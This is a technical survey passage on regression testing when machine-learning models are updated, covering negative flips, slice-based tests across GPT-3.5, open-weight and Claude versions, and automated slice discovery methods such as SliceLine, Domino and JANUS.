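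The seed-only rates are the background level against which a team has to compare any other flip count. On the paraphrase task, Xie and colleagues trained 20 old and 20 new copies of BERT-base and compared all 400 pairs. Negative flips averaged 4.3% (±1.5 points). When the new model was BERT-large, the average was 5.4% (±2.7 points). A team that retrains once and sees 5% therefore can't tell whether the larger model or the new seed caused it. The distinction hardly matters for a release decision, since users get the flips either way, but it matters a lot to an engineer looking for the cause.

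In one of the image experiments, Yan and colleagues trained an old model on 500 categories and a new one on all 1,000, then tested both on images from the original 500, a slice that anyone could have named beforehand. Accuracy on those images fell by 4.4 points, and 8.1% of them were negative flips. The new model had twice as many categories to confuse with one another. A team that adds a capability to a model should expect something similar and keep a slice for what the model could already do.

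### Behaviours that break together

The GLUE figures don't show which kinds of language caused predictions to break, so Xie and colleagues used CheckList, which generates test sentences from templates. In ten tests of 500 cases each, the models judged whether two sentences had the same meaning. For example, one test replaced an adjective with a synonym, and others turned active sentences into passive ones.

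They then replaced BERT-base with BERT-large, which raised accuracy on the ordinary paraphrase data. Negative flips made up 42% of the cases on the synonym test and 90% on one of the active–passive tests. Three other tests had almost none, but only because the old model had already failed nearly every case.

Models tended to pass or fail almost all the cases in a test. When a model fails this consistently, a slice test with 20 examples will reveal the problem about as reliably as one with 500. For the same reason, 500 cases from one template provide little more information than a handful.

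The seed strongly affected which behaviour collapsed. On a test of vocabulary about people, the first seed gave 14% negative flips, while the average over five seeds was 60%, give or take 35 points. A slice suite therefore has to run on the exact model that will go live, not one from an earlier training run with the same recipe.

### Five versions of GPT-3.5

A team can train BERT or ResNet itself, but Ma and colleagues studied what happens to an application when an outside company supplies the language model and changes it. They used five OpenAI models from the GPT-3.5 family, released between March 2022 and September 2023: text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003, two dated snapshots of gpt-3.5-turbo, and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. They treated each of the ten pairs of an older and a newer model as a possible update.

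The task was to label a text as toxic or non-toxic. One dataset held 1,000 comments from the Civil Comments platform, 41 of them toxic. The other held 174 GitHub discussions, 74 of them toxic. The four prompts were a bare instruction before the text, the same instruction after it, a detailed description of toxicity, and the bare instruction with two worked examples. The temperature was zero.

Ten pairs of models, four prompts and two datasets give 80 comparisons. Accuracy fell in 47 of them (58.8%), and in 33 of those it fell by more than five points. This probably overstates how often a real update does harm, because the ten pairs are drawn from only five models, so one unusual model affects several pairs. For example, text-davinci-003 was the most accurate of the five on Civil Comments with every prompt, so accuracy fell in all 12 comparisons there between it and a later model. Between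 consecutive releases, accuracy fell in 16 of 32 comparisons.

The same update could help one prompt and hurt another. Between the March and June 2023 snapshots of gpt-3.5-turbo, the bare instruction lost 9.6 points on Civil Comments, while the prompt with examples gained 4.1. A developer who used the general name "gpt-3.5-turbo" would have received this update automatically. On the same data, the detailed prompt worked best on four models in a row, but on the fifth it scored 8.7 points below the prompt with examples. A supplier's own test results are therefore a poor guide to how a model will perform in an application. The team has to test the model with the prompt it uses, and it should keep its old prompts because one of them may work better on the next version.

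After updating, 10.9% of individual predictions went from right to wrong, a change called a negative flip. Accuracy rose in 33 comparisons, and 29 of these had at least one negative flip, which is likely with hundreds of examples. The change from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 with the detailed prompt is more informative. It gained 7.7 points on Civil Comments, but 1.8% of the answers that had been right became wrong.

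Accuracy is an odd measure on Civil Comments because so few of the comments are toxic. A program that called every comment harmless would score 95.9%, higher than the 93.8% scored by the best combination of model and prompt in the study. Accuracy here mostly measures how rarely a model flags harmless comments. When accuracy with the bare instruction fell by 9.6 points, the net loss was 96 correct answers. At most 41 of those could have been on toxic comments, so at least 55 were on harmless ones.

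### Where the GPT-3.5 regressions fell

For the GitHub discussions, Ma and colleagues had labels from earlier research that recorded what had triggered the toxicity, what it was aimed at and how severe it was. They found that 90% of the regressions fell on toxic threads, which were 42.5% of the data. Some groups of toxic threads also had more than their share:

| Slice of the 74 toxic threads | Threads | Share of toxic threads | Share of regressions |
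|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered by politics | 19 | 25.7% | 33.3% |
| Aimed at code | 16 | 21.6% | 33.3% |
| Severe | 40 | 54.1% | 66.7% |

The researchers concluded that regression tests should check slices rather than single examples. One prediction in nine breaks when the model is updated, so tests on single examples would fail constantly. When a slice such as "toxicity aimed at code" fails, the developer knows where to look.

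That argument is sound as a matter of design, but the data support it unevenly. A toxic thread was about 12 times as likely to regress as a harmless one. The models have only two possible answers, however, so every regression on a toxic thread means that a newer model called it harmless. A single shift in how readily the models answer "toxic" could produce most of the pattern. On Civil Comments, the large drops came instead from newer models flagging harmless comments. Neither class is consistently more likely to regress, so a team would need a slice for each.

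The evidence on the smaller slices is much weaker. Two of them contain fewer than 20 threads, and pooling the flips from ten model pairs adds less information than it seems to. If the two oldest models get a thread right and the three newest get it wrong, that one thread counts as a regression in six of the ten pairs, and with four prompts it can count 24 times. A few such threads could account for the whole excess on politics or code.

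A team also could not run a useful test on slices of this size. With 16 threads, one net flip moves the score by more than six points, so a candidate held to a five-point tolerance would fail because of a single thread. An exact two-sided test at the 5% level would need at least six negative flips, even with no positive ones, and six is a drop of 37.5 points.

The shares also leave out positive flips. Between text-davinci-003 and the next model, accuracy on the GitHub data rose by 13 to 22 points, depending on the prompt. If many of those gains were also on toxic threads, then toxic threads are just where the models disagree, and accuracy on that slice may not have fallen. A slice test depends on the slice's net score, which Ma and colleagues did not report.

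### Predicting which answers will break

A team that knew in advance which inputs an update would break could fill its suite with them. The obvious candidates are borderline cases, where the old model was unsure. Yan and colleagues found that negative flips did have higher estimated uncertainty than other images, though not by enough to separate the two. Ma and colleagues measured certainty by asking each question 20 times at a higher temperature, and 63.8% of regressions were on inputs where all 20 answers agreed. (Some of these were less certain than they look. A model that gives the other answer 5% of the time will still agree with itself 20 times in a row about 36% of the time.)

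In August 2026 Sheng and Lu published a broader test, covering five updates within families of downloadable language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The six benchmarks covered multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. Each cell in the table below gives the share of the old model's right answers that the new model got wrong, with the change in accuracy in brackets.

| Benchmark | Qwen 2.5 → 3 | Llama 3 → 3.1 | Mistral 0.2 → 0.3 | Qwen 2 → 2.5 | Gemma 1.1 → 2 |
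|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 29% (+2.1) | 29% (−0.6) | 28% (+1.8) | 27% (+8.2) | 25% (+14.2) |
| GPQA (multiple choice) | 41% (+4.5) | 29% (+1.1) | 30% (+1.3) | 45% (+2.5) | 47% (+7.6) |
| GSM8K (easier maths) | 3% (+3.1) | 8% (+4.8) | 24% (+12.7) | 4% (+9.2) | 5% (+35.6) |
| MATH (harder maths) | 5% (+7.5) | 20% (+23.6) | 55% (+1.8) | 6% (+19.6) | 18% (+32.0) |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12% (+1.2) | 20% (+6.1) | 23% (+13.0) | 10% (+6.1) | 25% (+18.3) |
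| MBPP (programming) | 14% (+2.8) | 10% (+2.2) | 14% (+9.4) | 12% (+8.5) | 13% (+15.0) |

These rates look far higher than those for images, partly because the denominator is smaller. As a share of all questions, negative flips on MMLU-Pro were between 7% and 12%. Lucky guesses also raise the rates. On GPQA, where each question has four options, Qwen 2.5 got 33% right. If it knew some answers and guessed evenly on the rest, about two-thirds of its right answers were luck, and a successor that guessed afresh would miss three-quarters of those. A flip rate of 40% or 50% could therefore occur without any loss of knowledge. On such a benchmark, a slice test mostly measures noise, so a team should prefer examples that the current model gets right without guessing.

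Sheng and Lu then tested how well the new model's confidence in its own answer predicts negative flips, and whether any other signal improves the prediction. They scored each predictor by the chance that it ranks a random negative flip as riskier than a random answer that stayed right, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On MMLU-Pro, confidence alone scored 0.82 to 0.85, and signals available before comparing the two models' answers rarely added much. On HumanEval, confidence alone scored from 0.80 down to 0.42, which is worse than guessing.

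For harder mathematics and for code, it often helped to compare the probabilities that the old and new models assign to the same text. The gain still depended on the update, appearing in three of the five updates on MATH, and combining several signals seldom beat the best single one. Sheng and Lu hypothesize that the task matters because a multiple-choice answer is one decision, whereas a program can read fluently and still fail because of any line in it.

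All of these scores depend on already knowing that the old model was right. Without that knowledge, the score for confidence on MMLU-Pro fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, which is too low for a team to identify which live requests an update has broken.

They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. This clearly helped in only one case, where accuracy on HumanEval rose by 1.8 points, or about three problems, and they had picked the signal after seeing the results. Hard or borderline examples alone won't cover what an update may break, so a slice suite also needs examples that the current model answers confidently.

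### Spaces, capitals and typing errors

Another approach, metamorphic testing, alters an input in a way whose effect on the right answer is known. For example, a typing error should not change the label of a film review, while inserting "not" should often reverse it. *Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) presents a tool that applies such alterations and compares two versions of a text classifier. The tool uses only examples that both versions classify correctly before the alteration, and it flags a regression if the candidate version's pass rate on the altered examples has fallen by more than a set amount.

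One experiment tested the tool on a chain of four BERT-type models: a base model, a retrained one, a smaller one trained to imitate a larger model (distillation), and a copy of the smaller model that stores its numbers at lower precision (quantization). The tool flagged 16 of 81 comparisons, and 11 of those were serious enough to block a release. Distillation caused the most flags, and quantization caused only one.

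All 16 came from extra spaces, changed capitals or simulated typing errors. Task-specific tests, such as inserting a negation, produced none, although their pass rates fell by up to 4.8 points without reaching the threshold.

The paper's main example is from MultiNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Retraining raised accuracy from 46% to 73%, but on 7,513 examples that both versions got right, the pass rate when extra spaces were added fell from 69% to 45%. Sampling error does not explain a drop that large on so many examples. However, the base model was weak. A classifier that gives most inputs the same label will pass nearly any consistency test, so some of the old pass rate may reflect insensitivity to the input rather than skill.

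The ranking of update types is even less certain. Hossain and colleagues, who call their evaluation a pilot, tested only one model of each type, so they could not separate the effect of distillation from random variation between training runs, which Xie and colleagues had shown to be considerable. The evaluation does show that messy input deserves its own slice, because clean test sets contain little of it and the tool can generate more without new labels.

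The tool's reports were also easy to read. Seven of eight people in a user study identified which test had blocked the release.

### Checking the riskiest answers first

Running a new model on 10,000 inputs takes little compute, but checking its answers can take a lot of time. *RiskBlend* (Srinivasan and Raphael, 2026) gives the example of a physician who needs 10 to 15 minutes to review one prediction about a hospital patient. The paper's method ranks the inputs so that the reviewer sees likely negative flips first.

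The ranking combines four signals:

- how close the input lies to known negative flips in a labelled validation set;
- how far the predicted probability moved between versions;
- whether it crossed or came near the decision threshold;
- how much the surrounding training data changed.

RiskBlend weights each signal by how well it finds flips in the validation set. Srinivasan and Raphael tested it on four tabular datasets, with five types of classifier, four kinds of simulated update and 15 random seeds. The score is roughly one minus the average position of the negative flips in the ranked list, as a fraction of the list's length, so a random order scores about 0.5. RiskBlend's average score on each dataset was between 0.86 and 0.96, and it scored higher than every other method tested in each of the 80 combinations of dataset, classifier and update.

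The experiments compared RiskBlend with four weak baselines. One ordered inputs at random, and the other three used only the new model. They left out an obvious alternative, listing the inputs on which the two versions disagree, as Renggli and colleagues do to reduce labeling. If positive and negative flips each make up a share f of the inputs, the changed predictions fill the first 2f of the ranking, the average flip sits at position f, and the score is about 1 − f. Negative flips averaged 3.6% on the bank data and 14.0% on the credit-card data, so this simple list would score about 0.96 and 0.86, roughly the same as RiskBlend's 0.956 and 0.860.

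That calculation is rough because it uses averages, but it suggests that nearly all the benefit comes simply from comparing the two versions. The paper's own results also suggest this. Removing the threshold signal, which includes whether the class changed, reduced performance the most, while removing the separate signal for changes in probability slightly improved the ranking.

A ranking could still help when a team can't check every changed answer, or when nearly every answer changes, as with generated text, but Srinivasan and Raphael tested only tabular data with two classes. A team should also keep the ranked examples out of its slice scores, because examples chosen for their likely failures will make any model look bad.

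### Format and behaviour across Claude versions

All the studies described so far score an answer as right or wrong, but an application can also break because a correct answer arrives in the wrong form. In *Test Before You Deploy*, published in April, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) ran 25 programming prompts by hand, three to five times each, on seven versions of Anthropic's Claude, from Opus 3 and Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6. The prompts covered login functions, data validation and structured output such as JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data.

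Database and login code stayed stable, and most of the changes were in structured output. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript where the prompt called for Python, Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in an extra layer of metadata, and code from two models raised a different type of error than before. When a prompt left out some data, Haiku 3.5 filled in the JSON anyway, while three newer models returned it empty, citing security concerns. A program that expects a filled-in record will fail on the empty one, even though many people would call the newer behaviour better. Whether this counts as a regression depends on what behaviour the team had specified.

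The study gives examples but no rates, so it can't show how common such changes are. It also compares models of different sizes rather than successive versions of one product.

Chishti and colleagues report that a database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, and they suggest that Anthropic had changed something without announcing it. Chance explains the result just as well, since a model that fails a test one time in ten will pass five runs in a row 59% of the time. They acknowledge that they could not tell a change in the service from ordinary randomness, and that they set their pass thresholds by intuition. The practical suggestion is still sound despite these weaknesses. A team whose software reads the model's output should have slices that test format, and a program can check most of those without a human grader.

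### Training a model to keep its right answers

Developers can also reduce flips during training, usually with some trade-off. Yan and colleagues penalised the new model for departing from the old one's outputs, with extra weight where the old model was right. For the move from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50, this cut negative flips from 4.9% to 2.9% but also reduced the gain in accuracy from 4.4 points to 3.7. Averaging 16 networks on each side of a seed-only update cut flips from 6.4% to 1.7%, but each prediction then takes 16 times the computation. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues, 2023) blends the old and new weights. This adds no computation at run time and gave up to three times fewer flips at the same accuracy, though moving too close to the old weights loses the improvement. For updates that add categories, *Mitigating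 Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* reduced flips on ImageNet from 9.2% to 6.1% with no loss of overall accuracy, but it requires training an additional model and tuning a setting for each dataset. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to images that an attacker has altered. Slice tests are still needed with all these methods, because a lower total can hide a new failure. When Xie and colleagues trained BERT-large to imitate BERT-base, flips with one seed fell from 42% to zero on the synonym test but rose from 12.5% to 99.9% on a test of paraphrased sentences.

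### Fixed data and slices chosen afterwards

Every experiment here scored both versions on the same stored examples. This isolates the effect of the update, but it can't measure what users would have noticed, because a flip on a rare kind of input counts as much as one on a common kind. The test data also stay fixed while a live product's inputs change, so these experiments can't show how long a suite remains valid.

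The way the slices were chosen is a bigger weakness. Ma and colleagues searched the thread labels after the regressions had happened, and a search through enough labels will turn up an excess of regressions by chance. The template tests and altered inputs avoid some of this problem because their rules were set before anyone saw the results. But in none of these experiments did researchers choose slices and tolerances on early versions of a model and then count how many harmful later updates the tests caught. The five GPT-3.5 models would have allowed a small trial of that kind, with slices drawn from the first three and tested on the last two.

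## Benchmark experiments: finding slices automatically

Ma and colleagues could sort their GPT-3.5 regressions by topic because earlier researchers had labelled the threads by hand. Slice discovery algorithms look for such groups without a list of what to check. One family, which dates from 2018, searches combinations of recorded attributes. The other, whose best-known methods date from 2021 and 2022, groups examples that a neural network represents in similar ways, so it also works on images and text without recorded attributes. Both families look for slices where one model does badly, rather than slices where an update does harm.

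### Searching combinations of attributes

*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) introduced Slice Finder. The tool reports a slice if the model's errors on it exceed those on the rest of the data by at least a set amount and the difference passes a significance test. It gives priority to slices with few conditions and drops any slice covered by a broader one it has reported. If "Germany" qualifies, the tool does not report "Germany and bachelor's degree", even if the model does far worse on that narrower slice.

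Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, objected that this rule can hide the worst slices. They rank slices by a single score instead:

score = α (e_S / e − 1) − (1 − α)(n / |S| − 1).

Here e_S is the average error in slice S, e is the average error over all n examples, and |S| is the number of examples in the slice. The first term raises the score of slices with a high average error, the second lowers it for small slices, and α sets the balance between them. The whole dataset scores zero. SliceLine returns the K highest-scoring slices that score above zero and contain at least 32 examples or 1% of the data, whichever is larger.

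A team that wants to use SliceLine to find harm to small groups has to set α very close to 1. At α = 0.5, which Sagadeeva and Boehm describe as balanced, no slice can score above zero, because it would need to contain more errors than the whole dataset. At α = 0.95, even a very small slice must contain about 5% of all the errors to score above zero. In the worked example, the slice has 300 of the 10,000 examples and 60 of the candidate's 933 errors. The candidate's error rate there is more than twice its average, but SliceLine would report the slice only if α were above 0.966.

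Twenty attributes with five values each allow 6^20 combinations, or about 3.7 quadrillion. SliceLine starts with single conditions and adds one at a time. Each added condition can only reduce the number of examples in the slice and the number of errors among them, though the error rate can rise or fall. The algorithm can therefore use the counts for broader slices to calculate the highest score a narrower slice could reach, without looking at the data. If that score is zero or less, or would not reach the current top K, it skips the slice and everything narrower. It also skips slices that are too small. If 90 Portuguese requests out of 10,000 are too few, for instance, it never needs to examine Portuguese requests from business customers. None of the skipped slices could qualify for the top K, so SliceLine is guaranteed to find the true top K.

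*AutoSlicer* (2022) first searches within the slices that have the lowest p-values, assuming they are more likely to contain smaller significant slices. This order could delay finding a bad slice inside one with a higher p-value. *HiBug2* (2025) applies attribute search to images, using descriptive tags as the attributes. Its pruning made the search about 115 times faster than brute force for three-attribute combinations and about 510 times faster for four-attribute combinations.

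The main advantage of this family of methods for regression testing is that its output is already a rule, such as "language is Portuguese and customer type is business", which can be applied to new requests.

### Grouping similar examples

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to an input, with similar inputs getting similar numbers. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses three steps to look for clusters of errors among these embeddings.

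Domino first embeds every example with a model such as CLIP, which gives matching images and captions similar numbers. It then fits a mixture model, which assumes that each example comes from one of several hidden slices. Each slice has its own region of the embedding space, its own mix of right answers and its own mix of predictions. The fit maximises

Σ_i log Σ_j P(j) · P(z_i | j) · [P(y_i | j) · P(ŷ_i | j)]^γ,

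where j is a slice, z_i is the embedding of example i, y_i is its right answer and ŷ_i is the model's prediction. A large γ gathers examples with the same kind of mistake, while a small γ gathers examples with similar content. Last, Domino averages the embeddings in each slice, subtracts the average for the slice's most common class, and picks the phrase from a long list whose embedding matches best. For a bird detector that has learned to rely on sky, the ideal result is a group of false alarms on empty skies, with "sky" as its description.

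*The Spotlight* (2021), which partly inspired Domino, searches for a compact region with high loss, a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are. It doesn't distinguish between types of mistake, so missed birds and false alarms can end up in the same group. According to the paper, such a search can reveal a systematic error but can't prove that a model has none.

### Planting slices to measure recovery

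Nobody has a complete list of the groups on which a real model fails, so researchers build benchmarks by planting failures in chosen slices. Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In some, they made a subclass rare, at only 1% to 10% of its class in the training data. In others, they made the right answer correlate with something irrelevant, or mislabeled up to 30% of a subclass. They trained a model on each dataset and kept the case only if accuracy on the planted slice was at least 10 points lower. They also simulated models whose other errors were random, so that the planted slice was the only pattern in the errors.

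The usual measure is precision at 10, the share of planted-slice examples among the ten that the algorithm assigns most strongly to a group. Domino identified 36% of the planted slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For rare slices, it ranked the slice's exact name or a synonym first among thousands of phrases in about 35% of cases.

The choice of embedding made a large difference. On photographs with trained models, CLIP did no better than an embedding model trained only on images, but both beat the classifier's activations by nearly 15 points. When the failure came from a misleading correlation, Domino's mixture model did worse than a much simpler method that groups examples by correct label and prediction.

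Precision at 10 makes recovery look easier than it is because the scorer, who knows which examples are in the planted slice, picks the best-matching group. If 20% of the data belong to that slice, a set of ten random examples scores 0.20 on average, but the best of five such sets scores about 0.35 on average. In *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) scored chest X-ray classifiers this way, taking the best of up to five groups from test sets with 20% planted examples.

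The experiments also showed that recorded attributes can work better than a sophisticated embedding. When side-view X-rays were the rare slice, Domino scored 0.62 using the images and 0.91 using only the metadata, which recorded the view. When the planted fault was wrong labels, the image-based search scored 0.67, the same as the share of planted examples among all the classifier's errors, so the search added nothing. With metadata alone, more than half the runs on that fault produced no valid slice.

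### Concepts, a few human labels and objects within images

Ten good examples aren't enough for a slice test, because the test scores the whole group. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, May 2026) therefore also reports the share of the whole discovered group that belongs to the planted slice. The table shows both measures for one type of model.

| Dataset and planted slices | Domino, top ten | Domino, whole group | CB-SLICE, top ten | CB-SLICE, whole group |
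|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: birds on the wrong background | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| CelebA: blond men, women with heavy make-up | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| MetaShift: outdoor cats, indoor dogs | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| MNIST-Sum: certain pairs of digits | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

On Waterbirds, seven of Domino's top ten examples belonged to the target slice, but five in six examples in the whole group did not. A test built on that group would mostly have measured performance on examples outside the slice. Spotlight never scored above 0.25 for its top ten on these four datasets.

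CB-SLICE uses a concept bottleneck model, a classifier that first predicts concepts people can name, such as "blond hair", and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. The method changes each predicted concept in turn to see which ones most affect the predicted class on misclassified examples. It clusters those examples by their concept scores and describes each cluster by the concepts that most determine membership. On MNIST-Sum, where the task is to add two digits, it found a fault that nobody had planted, in which the model repeatedly predicted a 2 when the right-hand digit was a 3.

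A description such as "male, blond hair" is close to a usable rule. But the method needs concept labels for the data, and a team whose product doesn't use a concept model must train one as a substitute. The slices then describe the substitute's mistakes. The clusters also contain only errors, so to learn the model's accuracy on the group, the team has to apply the description to all its data.

Another way to get a rule is to ask people. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, November 2025) uses an algorithm that picks examples and asks an annotator whether they share an error pattern. It usually does best when it asks about the examples it is least sure of. The answers train a small classifier that decides whether any new example belongs to the slice. In tests on toxic comments, with existing labels standing in for the annotator, the classifier was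 85.8% accurate at identifying comments that readers had marked "disagree" after training on 250 of the 12,504 available labels. It learned slices about women or Christians from a few hundred labels, but its performance on some slices based on readers' reactions barely improved with fewer than 1,000.

Accuracy around that level is too low for a rare slice. If the slice makes up 3% of traffic and the classifier is right 85.8% of the time on both members and non-members, it selects about 257 true members and 1,377 others from 10,000 inputs. Only 16% of the resulting test set belongs to the slice. Someone would have to check the selected examples, but checking 1,634 is much less work than checking 10,000.

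Object detectors need a different method, because one photograph can contain five bicycles that the model finds and one that it misses. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write hypotheses in plain words, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". Some come from general knowledge and others from captions of the data. A model that handles both images and text then scores how well each object fits each hypothesis, and the method keeps a hypothesis if errors rise as the fit gets closer.

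Experts defined the benchmark's 42 slices of real detection and segmentation errors, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching objects to them. On the detection slices, GH-ESD's precision at 10 was 0.73, against 0.63 for HiBug2. It also produced far fewer slices for people to review, 102 against HiBug2's 3,666. But the benchmark is easier than real use because its builders replaced the detectors' output with the correct answer for every object outside the 42 slices. This removed the unrelated errors that normally make slices harder to find.

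The check on each hypothesis can also pass one that has no steady trend. It measures the slope within small windows of objects with similar fit and keeps the steepest, so a single noisy window can be enough. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also tried a rank correlation with a significance test, which is safer and did about as well (an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.78 against 0.77).

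Scores from different papers are hard to compare. On Waterbirds, Domino's precision at 10 is 1.00 in the GH-ESD paper and between 0.53 and 0.72 in the CB-SLICE paper, which used different models and drew its validation images from the training set.

### Groups that do not recur

Finding a planted slice is easier to interpret than finding one in ordinary data. A search through thousands of combinations will always turn up some with high error rates, and many of those rates will be partly due to chance. Slice Finder controls for this statistically. Sagadeeva and Boehm left such control out of SliceLine, arguing that large minimum slice sizes and manual inspection make false discoveries unlikely.

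Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, tested that assumption in June with a procedure called JANUS. An auditor fixes a list of yes/no properties, such as "the question is long", before seeing any errors. JANUS splits the examples into a discovery half and a holdout half. On the discovery half, it measures how much the model's error rate differs between examples with and without each property. It then makes decoys by shuffling a property's yes/no values among the examples. A decoy has no real connection with the errors, so any difference it shows is due to chance.

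Let L be the number of real properties and K the number of decoys. If R real properties and D decoys show a difference of at least τ, the estimated share of chance findings is

(L / K) · D / R.

JANUS uses the lowest τ that keeps this share at or below 10%. Suppose 6 of 10 properties and 5 of 200 decoys reach a certain difference. Chance would account for about 10 × 5/200 = 0.25 of the six properties, or 4%, so all six go forward. Each must then show a difference of at least 10 points in the same direction on the holdout half.

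Repantis and colleagues ran three audits of Claude Haiku 4.5. In the first, they wrote 160 questions about linked tables and deliberately made some harder by requiring more lookups. The error rate was 65% on questions with long chains of lookups and 7.5% on the others. JANUS confirmed six patterns, five of them versions of this one. The other two audits used public benchmarks, and there it confirmed nothing:

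| Audit | Questions | Error rate overall | Error rate in SliceLine's groups | Patterns JANUS confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked tables | 160 | 36% | 88–95% | 6 |
| MuSiQue | 150 | 44% | 55–57% | 0 |
| LongBench v2 | 115 | 51% | 85–93% | 0 |

In a separate analysis of LongBench v2, 20 of 34 properties showed a difference of at least 10 points on the discovery half, but only one beat 95% of the decoys. Questions about texts dense with names had an error rate 36 points lower than the rest on the discovery half, but the gap was only 5 points on the holdout half.

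This is good evidence that high-error groups in small datasets need checking, but it isn't evidence that SliceLine's groups were false. JANUS tested single properties and a few fixed combinations, and never ran the holdout check on SliceLine's own combinations. With samples this small, JANUS would also confirm a real 15-point difference less than 10% of the time, and the difference would have to be 36 to 47 points for JANUS to confirm it 80% of the time.

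The decoys contributed little. Standard permutation tests, which shuffle the errors instead, confirmed the same six patterns when set to the same 10% limit with the usual correction for multiple tests. On LongBench data with every real pattern removed, JANUS confirmed at least one pattern in 8.5% of runs, against 1.4% for the standard method. Raising the number of decoys from 100 to 1,000 more than halved JANUS's rate. A team could use the standard test instead of decoys and keep the holdout half.

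### Whether people can name the groups

Domino and similar tools rely on someone to look at a group of examples and see what they have in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 15 computer-science students. Each student looked at 12 groups of 20 photographs and wrote down where an object-detection model seemed to fail, such as "broccoli on pizza". Some groups came from Domino, some from another embedding method called PlaneSpot, and some were random samples of the model's errors.

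The researchers then collected new photographs matching each description, including ones the model got right. They counted a description as correct if accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 percentage points below the average for that type of object. Among the 136 descriptions with enough matching photographs, 73% of Domino's were correct, compared with 49% of PlaneSpot's and 35% of those for the random errors. Only Domino's lead over the random errors was statistically significant.

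Students' descriptions were no more likely to be correct when they fitted most of the photographs in a group. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs fitted, the description was correct 60% of the time, about the same as the 61% for all groups from the two algorithms. Johnson and colleagues offer a convincing explanation. The algorithms look for errors, so they can pick out the failures from a larger group that the model mostly handles well. Twenty missed stop signs in snow can suggest that the model fails on snowy stop signs, even if it finds most of them.

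Three students described each group, and for 75% of the algorithms' groups, at least one student described something different from the others. The students had no special knowledge of the images and saw only 20 at a time, so an expert might do better. But checking the descriptions on new photographs took no special expertise, and it identified the wrong ones.

### From a discovered group to a slice test

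The team first has to write a membership rule that depends only on the input. Attribute search provides one directly. Domino's grouping also uses the right answer and the current model's prediction, so a team can't apply it unchanged to unlabelled traffic, and the group's membership could shift when the model changes. The team therefore needs to turn a Domino group into a written description, a filter or a small classifier. If the rule relies on another model, the team should fix that model's version, or an update to it will change the test without the team noticing.

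The next step is to confirm each suspected slice on examples that were not used in the search. Johnson and colleagues ranked images by their similarity to each description, checked by hand which ones matched, and labelled up to 40. They also suggest looking for counter-evidence, meaning cases that fit the description but that the model gets right. Most tools show more examples like the ones that prompted the idea, which encourages users to believe it.

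The baseline also needs fresh examples. Suppose the search picks a group partly because the current model scored 60% there by chance, when its true accuracy is 80%. If a candidate with a true accuracy of 75% is tested on new data and compared with that 60%, it will look 15 points better, although it is 5 points worse. The team should therefore discard the score from the search and run both models on the new examples.

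Forty examples may confirm a 20-point weakness, but a regression test needs hundreds or thousands because it has to detect much smaller changes. The team can find more examples by applying the membership rule to unlabelled traffic. If there is too little traffic, the team can write new cases. *ProbeAgent* (2026) does this for AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks. It diagnoses a failure, builds a new task around the same error, checks that the task is valid, and runs the same agent on it to see whether the error recurs. Written cases may not resemble what users send, so they belong in a separate slice.

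Finally, the team sets a tolerance, which is how much worse a future model is allowed to do on the group than the current one. The team can't get this number from the search, because the search measures how badly the current model does on the group, which has little bearing on how much further decline to accept.

### Groups that only the candidate harms

Searching the current model's errors is a poor way to find future regressions. In the worked example, the current model is wrong on 10% of the slice and 10% of everything else, so its error rate doesn't distinguish the slice from the rest of the data, even though the candidate doubles the error rate there. A slice with many errors also has few correct answers that an update could break. On the LongBench group where Claude Haiku 4.5 was wrong 93% of the time, no update could lower accuracy by more than seven percentage points.

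Searching the candidate's errors is better, but it mixes old faults with new ones. It returns groups on which both models perform poorly, including some on which the candidate has improved.

Negative flips are a more direct target. Suppose the slice has 42 negative and 12 positive flips, as in the earlier example, while 2% of the examples outside it flip negatively and 3% positively. The negative flip rate is then 14% in the slice and 2% outside it, which distinguishes the slice much more clearly than either model's error rate does.

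With little change, SliceLine could search for groups with many negative flips by counting each negative flip as an error and everything else as correct. But such a group may have just as many positive flips, in which case its score hasn't fallen. Ranking groups by net loss (negative flips minus positive flips) solves this, but SliceLine couldn't prune on net loss, because adding a condition can remove positive flips and make the net loss larger. It could prune on the number of negative flips instead, since net loss never exceeds that number and adding conditions never increases it. SliceLine would also have to measure the loss in points rather than divide it by the average change, which makes no sense when the candidate is better on average. Domino could be adapted by replacing the right answer and prediction in its mixture model with the type of flip.

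The example has only 236 negative flips, compared with 933 errors by the candidate, so the search is more likely to find chance patterns and the holdout check is more important. Some groups may also appear in only one training run, since Xie and colleagues found that a new random seed could change which behaviour collapsed. Repeating the search over several past updates would show which groups break often enough to justify a permanent test.

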